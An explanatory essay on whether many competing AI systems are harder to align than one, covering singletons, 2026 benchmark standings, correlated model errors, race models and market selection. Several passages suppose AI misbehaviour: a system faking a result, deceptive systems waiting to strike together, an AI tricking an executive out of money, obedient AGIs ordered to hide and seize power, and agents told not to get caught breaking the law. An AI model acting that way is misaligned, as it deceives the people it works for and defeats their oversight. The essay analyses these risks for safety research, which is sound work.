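# Many competing AI systems: why they might be harder to align than one, and how far interpretability offsets the risk

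## What is a multipolar AI world, and do we live in one?

In a multipolar AI world, several actors, whether companies or states, have comparably powerful AI systems, and none can overrule the others. In a unipolar world, one AI system, or one actor that controls AI, can overrule everyone else. Writers on the future of AI have argued since the 2000s about which is coming. Researchers also disagree about what having many systems means for alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Some think alignment is harder to achieve when many developers are building powerful systems at once. Others think having many systems would keep people safe if one of them went wrong.

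Alignment is a matter of degree. A system might do what its users want in almost every task but occasionally fake a result to finish one. How much this matters depends on the task. The definition also doesn't require the intentions to be good. A system that helps its owner cheat a competitor is well aligned with its owner. This is one reason a world full of aligned systems could still go badly.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

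Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) borrows the term "singleton" from set theory for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and who gets which territory. A superintelligent machine, one far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would be a singleton if no other entity could thwart its plans. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would also be a singleton. Bostrom also counts a moral code if nearly everyone follows it and enforces it on the rest.

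This makes "singleton" a broader term than "unipolar". Suppose a dozen countries with a dozen rival AI systems signed a treaty that they could enforce on themselves and everyone else. That arrangement would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though none of the AI systems dominated the others. On his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and they may contain any amount of variety.

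The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short wiki entry, defines a multipolar scenario more loosely, as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that definition, a world is still multipolar if one developer could take over tomorrow but chooses not to. It seems better to ask whether anyone could take over, because everyone's safety in such a world depends on one developer's restraint, which is the situation that people who favour plurality want to avoid.

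Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The book treats having this advantage and using it to form a singleton as separate questions. The advantage is also relative. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage therefore depends on the size of the lead over everyone else, and no fixed level of AI capability guarantees it.

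### Bostrom's bet and Hanson's

In 2005, Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies. He thought better surveillance and AI might help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder it. He had reservations about a singleton, because if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state today can lose ground to its neighbours or lose its people to emigration, but a bad singleton would face neither pressure because it would have no neighbours.

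*Superintelligence* explains how the speed of takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, could determine whether one project dominates. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project in a new technology was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A six-month lead would be decisive if takeoff lasted a week, but would matter little if it lasted thirty years. According to Grace's summary, the gap also depends on how quickly ideas leak and whether a government regulates the winning project or seizes its gains. Chapter 11 of the book covers the multipolar case, starting with what happens to human wages once machines can do every human job.

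The economist Robin Hanson argued early on that many AI systems are likelier than one. He debated this on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in the second half of 2008, and they and their colleagues later turned the exchange into a book. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, describes a rematch before a live audience. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky, who spoke for the motion, led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it. Hanson put little weight on his win because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

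Hanson's argument starts from his view that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts. Many teams make small improvements to those parts and sell them. To pull ahead, a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources would therefore have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and he could not see how it would. He also doubted that one brilliant design would be enough. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable choices.

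Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, quantified the same doubt in a guest passage of Grace's post. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely. The objection is good, but it weakens as projects grow. By the same estimate, a team with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase, and a state that directed a tenth of the world economy would need far less.

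### What "many systems" and "harder to align" can mean

"Many AI systems" can mean many developers, many distinct models or many running copies of one model, and these numbers can change independently. The research institute Epoch AI has scores for 168 models released since the start of 2023, from far fewer developers. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.4, a Pro version, a mini version and a nano version within twelve days in March 2026. A popular model also runs as many copies at once, each working on a different user's task.

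Grace points out that all the instances of one AI could jointly be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control them. A developer might sell versions of its system to a range of organisations, each version modified for the buyer's goals. In one sense that AI would have taken over the world, but the buyers would hold the power. How to count AI systems depends on the concern. If the concern is that competition makes companies careless, the number of developers matters. If the concern is a hidden flaw, a million copies of one model may be closer to one system than to a million, since they all have the flaw.

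"Multipolar" can describe many developers competing before anyone has superintelligence, or many superintelligences coexisting afterwards. Neither situation guarantees the other. A race among many developers can end with one winner who shuts the rest out, which is roughly what Bostrom feared, and a single developer could reach superintelligence alone and then license it to every government on Earth. People often use the word without distinguishing the two situations, but arguments that work for one can fail for the other. Arguments about competitive pressure on safety work apply mostly to the period before superintelligence, while arguments about whether superintelligent systems would keep each other in check apply to the period after.

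"Harder to align" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that each system is less well aligned than a lone developer's would be, for instance because racing leaves less time for safety work. It can mean that every developer is as careful as a lone developer would be, but all the systems are less likely to be aligned because there are more of them. Or it can mean that every system does exactly what its owner wants, but together they produce a result that no owner wanted. In Bostrom's arms race, for example, each state's AI does what that state wants, and the outcome is ruinous for all the states.

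Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Evidence that competition erodes safety work, for example, does not show that well-aligned systems would fight. The claims also call for different remedies. Better alignment techniques would help with careless developers and with the risk that one of many systems goes wrong, but they would not help with the arms race, where the systems are already obedient.

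### How many poles there are in 2026

For now, the actors to count are frontier developers, meaning companies or state bodies whose best AI system is close to the most capable in existence. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that rate can be used to convert a gap in points into a rough gap in months. The table gives the scores of six developers' best models as of June 2026, with the conversion to months in the last column.

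| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | about a week |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 7 months |
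| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 months |

Moonshot and DeepSeek, both Chinese, and the American company xAI had models a little lower, between 148.9 and 151.4.

The lags in months are imprecise. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 158 to 170, overlaps with its range for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 153 to 163. The lags also depend on release dates. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, its score was less than a point below the best at the time, 155.9. Google's five-month lag in the table therefore mostly reflects the age of its flagship model, and a new release could immediately eliminate it.

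GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023, and no model since has led for 100. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* correctly reports that the leading model changed 17 times, but that count is misleading if read as changes between companies, because one OpenAI model often overtook another. From August 2025 to June 2026, an OpenAI model led the index on all but 23 days in November and December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

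The margins between the leading models were tiny. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model, and the two scored 155.9 and 155.6. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new leader and warns that some of the differences lie within the error. OpenAI seems to have usually been narrowly ahead rather than dominant, with at least one rival close enough that a slightly different choice of benchmarks might have reversed the order.

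Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run, alter or inspect them, trail the leading companies' models. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the overall record for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, up from three in its October 2025 comparison. This test was lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older record-holder if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a plainly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

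The open models may be further behind than that. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves. Because of this secrecy, any index of published scores can miss a company's lead, which is a limitation of the whole table. Still, a lag of about half a year means that anyone with enough hardware can soon do what only two or three companies can do now. More people then operate powerful AI, even though the number of frontier developers stays the same.

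The world looks less multipolar when counted by country. In another comparison by Epoch AI, every record-holder since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Bostrom expected that large powers might want to take control of AI projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. If the US government did that, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would become one pole, and the relevant gap would be between the US and China.

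By this definition, the world of 2026 is multipolar. Two companies are almost level, several more are within a year of them, and nothing in these figures suggests that anyone can overrule the rest. On this narrow point, Hanson's expectation has held up better than Bostrom's, though Bostrom's was about what happens during a takeoff.

The main reason the balance may not last is that AI could speed up AI research. If a developer's best system helps build the next one, the leading developer also improves fastest, and a lead of weeks that once would have closed can widen. According to Grace's account of Bostrom's book, when progress is accelerating, a project that starts only just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

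## Does adding AI systems make it likelier that one fails badly?

The simplest argument that a multipolar world is more dangerous is that each added system is another that could be misaligned. Suppose that each of N systems has an independent probability p of being aligned, and that the outcome is good only if all of them are. The chance of a good outcome is then pᴺ. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, ten systems have a 35% chance of all being aligned. Making each system ten times less likely to be misaligned barely helps if there are also ten times as many systems. At 99% each, a hundred systems have a 37% chance of all being aligned.

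The two results are so close because the expected number of failures is one in both cases, whether ten systems each fail 10% of the time or a hundred each fail 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance that all the systems are aligned, ten systems would each need to be about 99% reliable, and a hundred would each need to be about 99.9% reliable. If the number of systems grows tenfold, developers have to make failures about ten times rarer to keep the same chance that all of them are aligned.

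Since alignment is a matter of degree, p has to mean something like the chance that a system never does anything catastrophic in the period we care about, not simply the chance that it is "aligned". The AI researcher Andrew Critch raised this problem in an online exchange with Paul Christiano. Critch thought it unsafe to round a number very close to 1 up to 1, because 1 to the power of a million is 1, while 0.9999 to the power of a million is almost 0 (about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

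*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch wrote with David Krueger, gives a reason to expect large numbers of AI systems. Once one person can delegate a task to an AI system, others will want to do the same, so the capability is "likely to be replicated many times over". But copies of one model share its flaws, so their risks of failing badly aren't fully independent.

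### How many aligned systems are enough?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume much worse odds of alignment and reach the opposite conclusion. In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, they suppose that only one AI in ten is aligned. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, the chance that it is aligned is one in ten. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. They think humanity is more likely to survive in the second case because it would have powerful advocates.

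The counting argument implies that a world with many AI systems will almost certainly go badly. Even with only ten systems, the chance that all of them are aligned is one in ten billion. Both sides have their arithmetic right, but they disagree about how many aligned systems a good outcome requires. The counting argument uses the weakest-link rule, under which one misaligned system is enough to prevent a good outcome. At the other extreme, one aligned system might be enough to protect everyone. Between these extremes, the outcome might depend on whether most systems are aligned. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under each rule, with ten independent systems.

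| Chance that each system is aligned | One system alone | All ten must be aligned | At least six of ten | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.998 | almost 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |

One system is always safer than ten under the weakest-link rule, and ten are always safer if one aligned system is enough. Under majority rule, ten are safer only if each has more than about a 58% chance of being aligned. They are much safer than one system at 90%, but much less safe at 40%, where the majority will probably be misaligned.

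Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that humanity can survive if a "critical mass" of the superintelligences are aligned; they don't claim that one would be enough. They think people might keep some influence even when most are misaligned, by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. But they don't estimate the critical mass, and their argument is very sensitive to it. If there are a hundred superintelligences, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance of a good outcome is 98% if five aligned ones are enough, but only 0.2% if twenty are needed. In the second case, humanity would be far better off with a single system that has a 10% chance of being aligned.

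This happens because the share of aligned systems in a large population will almost certainly be close to 10%. A large population therefore removes most of the uncertainty, but this helps only if 10% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that a world with many superintelligences could go badly even if many of them are aligned, because humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long war between them. They call their preference for a multipolar world tentative, and it's reasonable only if such wars are rare.

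### When one bad system is enough

The number of misaligned systems a world can survive depends mostly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to do damage compared with preventing it. Suppose a misaligned system could design and release a deadly virus in a week, but developing a vaccine took a year. Nine aligned systems working on the vaccine wouldn't save the people who died in the meantime, so the weakest-link rule would be roughly right. If the misaligned system instead tried to empty bank accounts guarded by nine equally capable systems, it might achieve very little.

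In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explored the extreme case by imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, perhaps by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. In that world, almost everyone's good intentions would not protect people, because a few would want to destroy a city and nobody could stop them all. Fortunately, because of physics, nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to get.

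The balance can also change as both sides invest more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), who argued that extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. In cyber security, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If each side can find only one flaw in a large program, they'll probably find different ones, and the attacker will get in. Once the defender can find nearly all the flaws, the attacker has almost nothing left to use.

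Even when attackers and defenders have equally good AI tools, improving those tools can raise the risk before lowering it. Suppose a program has ten flaws, which an attacker and a defender look for independently. If each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 61% chance of finding at least one that the defender misses. If AI tools raise both sides' chances to 50% per flaw, the attacker's chance of success rises to 94%. If the tools improve further, to 99% per flaw, it falls to 9%.

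The improvement depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find, which a hospital running ten-year-old software may never do. It also depends on the number of flaws being limited, as it is in a program. Nobody can remove the weaknesses of the human immune system one by one. The world could therefore become fairly tolerant of misaligned systems in cyber security but stay close to the weakest-link rule in biology, and the overall risk would then depend mostly on the most dangerous field.

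Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that an advantage for attackers also makes a unipolar world more likely, because the first superintelligence could disable its rivals before they had defences. A world where one bad system can cause a catastrophe may therefore not stay multipolar for long.

### Obedient systems with bad owners

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that a large number of AGIs would be dangerous even if they were all perfectly obedient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and because obedience seems easier to build than good values.

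Unless somebody stops the spread, more and more people will own an AGI that can improve itself. Herd asks how long it would be before one owner told their AGI to hide, get smarter and take over. The AGI might build self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and develop weapons there until it had one that would work. Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking even though everyone would be better off at peace. This game would be played only once, with a growing number of players, and whoever attacked first would probably win.

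Herd's argument is the weakest-link rule applied to owners. The probability p becomes the chance that an owner never gives such an order. Better alignment techniques don't raise p, and if anything they make the order more likely to succeed.

After discussing the argument with readers, Herd added that humanity could probably survive for a while, though not indefinitely, if a few governments owned a handful of superintelligent systems. If five owners each had a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of fifty years without an attack would be about 8%. Lasting safety would therefore require lowering the yearly risk, for example through treaties, and not just keeping the number of owners at five.

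Somebody could try to stop the spread with what Herd calls a "pivotal act", an action that prevents anyone else from developing AGI. He thinks this would be difficult for the first AGIs, which would probably have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, and that could start a nuclear war. One commenter under *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argued that this difficulty contradicts the idea that the first attacker wins for good, because a permanent win would have to stop everyone else from building a rival and so would itself be a pivotal act.

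A reply in the same discussion was that a pivotal act might be possible but bloody. Decent owners would then put it off, and the worst owner might act first. This seems to support Herd's argument, but only for attacks that are too terrible for a decent government to attempt and still easy enough for a malicious owner to carry out before anyone notices.

Other commenters doubted that attackers would have such an advantage. One thought biotechnology was the only field that came close to favouring whoever moved first. Another pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, so the AGIs could tell their owners when a fight for control was likely to end in disaster and a deal was available. Such advice would help with short-sighted or frightened owners, but much less with an owner who understood the risk and wanted to rule the world anyway.

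Herd compared AI with nuclear weapons, which humanity has survived so far with only nine countries having them. A commenter questioned the "only", suggesting that more nuclear powers may mean more deterrence, because everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor. But deterrence works only if the victims know whom to punish, and the attacker in Herd's scenario hides first. Nuclear weapons have also spread slowly, reaching nine countries in eighty years, while open-weight AI models trail the best ones by only about half a year. Herd's argument is fairly weak if a few governments control all the powerful systems and watch one another closely, but much harder to answer if anyone can download such a system.

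### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently, and there are good reasons to doubt that today's systems do. Most are large language models, which different companies train in similar ways on huge, overlapping collections of text. In 2025, two research groups measured how similar the models' mistakes were.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. It used results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, which had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, the average pair matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, which had the answers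 of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most questions had nine wrong options. The average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on Helm. So did models with the same architecture, the basic design of the network. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

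Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Two unrelated models could make the same choice because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, or because the official answer is itself wrong. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together, which is what the counting argument depends on.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to answering this. It starts with how often two models agree and corrects for the agreement we'd expect by chance, given how accurate they are:

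similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. If two independent models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so a joint failure is more than five times as likely as it would be if they were independent. The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

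Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band. They used only pairs from different developers, so that similarities between a model and its direct descendants wouldn't distort the result. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models given extra training to follow instructions, and using a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

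When models make similar mistakes, it is harder to use one to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes how several models that share a blind spot can all approve the same bad work, so that the person in charge takes their agreement as a sign that the work is good.

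Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings were independent. Some of this overlap is appropriate, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on being ranked higher by another.

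None of this directly measures alignment. Choosing a wrong answer in an exam isn't deception, and two models with the same gaps in their knowledge could behave very differently when they have a chance to cheat. Both studies also predate the leading models of 2026. They make it hard to believe that different models' ordinary mistakes are completely independent, but it would take a further argument to show that misalignment is shared too.

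### Would alignment fail everywhere at once?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argues in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that advanced AI systems are likely to be either all aligned or all misaligned, and to about the same degree. One reason is that organisations tend to copy what has worked for others, even when it has known safety problems. If so, it is especially important to align the first advanced system, because later ones will probably inherit its flaws.

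A critic in the discussion replied that alignment depends a lot on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job, which will differ between uses. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mainly determines which task it does and wouldn't change whether it was really trying to do what people asked. That may be true when a company fine-tunes a model to process insurance claims, but somebody who wants a harmful model can fine-tune it for that purpose. A commenter on Herd's post similarly argued that it's easy to remove good values from an open model and leave it merely obedient, with little loss of ability.

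Suppose again that each of ten systems has a 90% chance of being aligned, but now there's a 50% chance that a single factor determines the outcome for all ten, perhaps because their developers all rely on a training method that either works or doesn't. Otherwise, their outcomes are independent.

| What a good outcome requires | Independent systems | 50% chance of a shared fate | Certain shared fate |
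|---|---|---|---|
| All ten aligned | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| At least six aligned | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| At least one aligned | almost 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

When the systems tend to succeed or fail together, the figure under every rule moves closer to 0.9, the figure for a single system. If one misaligned system is enough to ruin everything, this lowers the risk, and the counting argument has overstated the danger. If people were relying on the aligned systems to deal with the others, it raises the risk. The chance that all ten fail rises from one in ten billion to one in twenty. The expected number of misaligned systems is still one in every column, but the failures are more likely to happen together.

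*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety techniques. If any one of ten techniques is enough to keep a system safe, and each fails independently 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. That is far better than one technique that fails 1% of the time. But if there is a 50% chance that the ten all work or all fail together, they would all fail 5% of the time, and the single technique would be better. Many safeguards, or many AI systems, are much less reassuring if they depend on the same idea.

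Shared failures could also deprive developers of the chance to learn from small ones. If systems fail independently, one may do something alarming early on, while the rest still work, and developers can respond. Hubinger worries that deceptive systems with similar goals would wait until they could all act together. His critic expects smaller deceptions to come first, such as an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money and spends it on something else. That seems likely unless AI systems learn to judge when they can get away with deception before they ever try it. Other developers would also learn less from a lone failure if they treated it as one company's mistake and kept using the same method.

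Owners are much less likely to share malicious motives in this way. Two companies that use the same training method may produce models with the same hidden flaw, but their customers don't all decide to start a pandemic at the same time. Owners' motives are sometimes correlated, as when the threat of war pushes several governments to act at once, but each owner is mostly a separate risk. A new developer that copies existing methods may therefore add little to the chance of an accidental catastrophe, but everyone who gets control of its model adds another chance of a deliberate one.

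## Does competition lead developers to build less well aligned systems?

The calculations so far have treated each system's chance of being aligned as fixed, no matter how many developers there are. Competition might lower that chance for every system at once.

To make a system aligned, a developer gives up some time, money or capability, a loss called the alignment tax. It might test a model for three months before releasing it, pay researchers to study the model's behaviour, or train the model to refuse tasks that customers would pay for. For a lone developer, three extra months of testing means selling the product three months later. If it has rivals, it may also lose customers to them, along with the money those customers would have provided to train its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic were about a week apart on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, so even a short delay could change which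 of them ranks first.

The tax also includes computing power, because the chips that run safety experiments could be training the next product. OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team meant to find ways to align much more capable systems. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly broke the promise.

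Advocates of racing often reason as if developers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with example payoffs for two developers. If both take their time, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs because racing makes war and loss of control over AI more likely, which would hurt the winner too. If these dangers cut the value of winning from 4 to 2.5, for example, a country does best to go slowly when its rival does, and racing makes sense only against a rival that will race anyway. They accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too.

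### Why teams that fear a disaster still cut corners

Knowing that a disaster would hurt everyone may not stop developers from racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that know the risk and would suffer from the disaster themselves.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

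A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The other parameter, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 2, the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is twice as large as the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

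Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All the teams choose the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. However, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own choice alone, when the gain equals the cost:

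s = µ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would both choose complete safety. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. The extra chance of winning from cutting corners is the same in both cases. But with five teams, each expects to lose most of the time, so its own recklessness rarely matters to it.

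The table shows the chance of disaster for µ = 2, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for three states of knowledge.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

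More teams and more hostility between them both increase the risk. Two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities create about as much risk (42%) as five teams that are half as hostile (45%).

Knowing every team's capability also makes things worse, because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows. A leader ahead of the second team by Δ can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), which is 0.67 with two teams but only 0.33 with five. This version of the model is the most like 2026, when public benchmarks show who is ahead and how small the lead is.

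Extra teams don't always add risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams therefore lowers the risk. With µ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, argued that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. If so, developers in a race would keep the most basic precautions but might drop the ones that customers don't notice. The model also assumes a single finish line, whereas real developers release one system after another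 and can learn from failures that fall short of a disaster.

### When a close race is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models a race between two states that have the option of waiting. Both states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without any risk, so waiting can be worthwhile.

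In this model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is slightly behind and desperate not to lose may deploy something it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race, where those who are level have a fair chance without cheating and those far behind have given up, but someone a little way back might win by taking a short cut. The state that is behind takes this risk only if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win with. Otherwise, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

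Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, where enmity is low, neither state deploys its most powerful version if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both states deploy it at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety improvements reduce the risk, and the problem is smaller when enmity is high, because the states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

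This second model undermines the simple rule that small leads are bad for safety, but it gives less support to the idea that extra developers are harmless. The main results still hold with three racers, and Stafford and colleagues suspect that more competitors would add risk when the leaders are level, since each would have less hope of reaching a safe version first. Enmity has the most consistent effect, in that reducing it never makes a disaster more likely in either model.

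It therefore matters whether rivals believe they are in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, even though US politicians often talk as if it were. It quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the paper is right about China, the US could push China into a race by racing against it.

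### What do markets select for?

Competition could also affect alignment without any developer deciding to cut corners. Customers choose some AI systems over others, companies copy the successful ones, and the rest disappear. Over time, this selection determines which kinds of systems are in use, whatever their developers intended.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions and to go through many generations in the time humans need for one. He also argues that selection usually produces selfish behaviour.

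Hendrycks's argument rests largely on an example in which one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when a crime would be profitable and hard to detect. It will therefore tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

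He contrasts this with an optimistic story in which one well-meaning laboratory works out how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to compete, so its researchers shape nearly all the AI in the world. He thinks this is highly improbable. His argument therefore applies to a world with many developers, since a dominant laboratory could refuse to sell the ruthless version.

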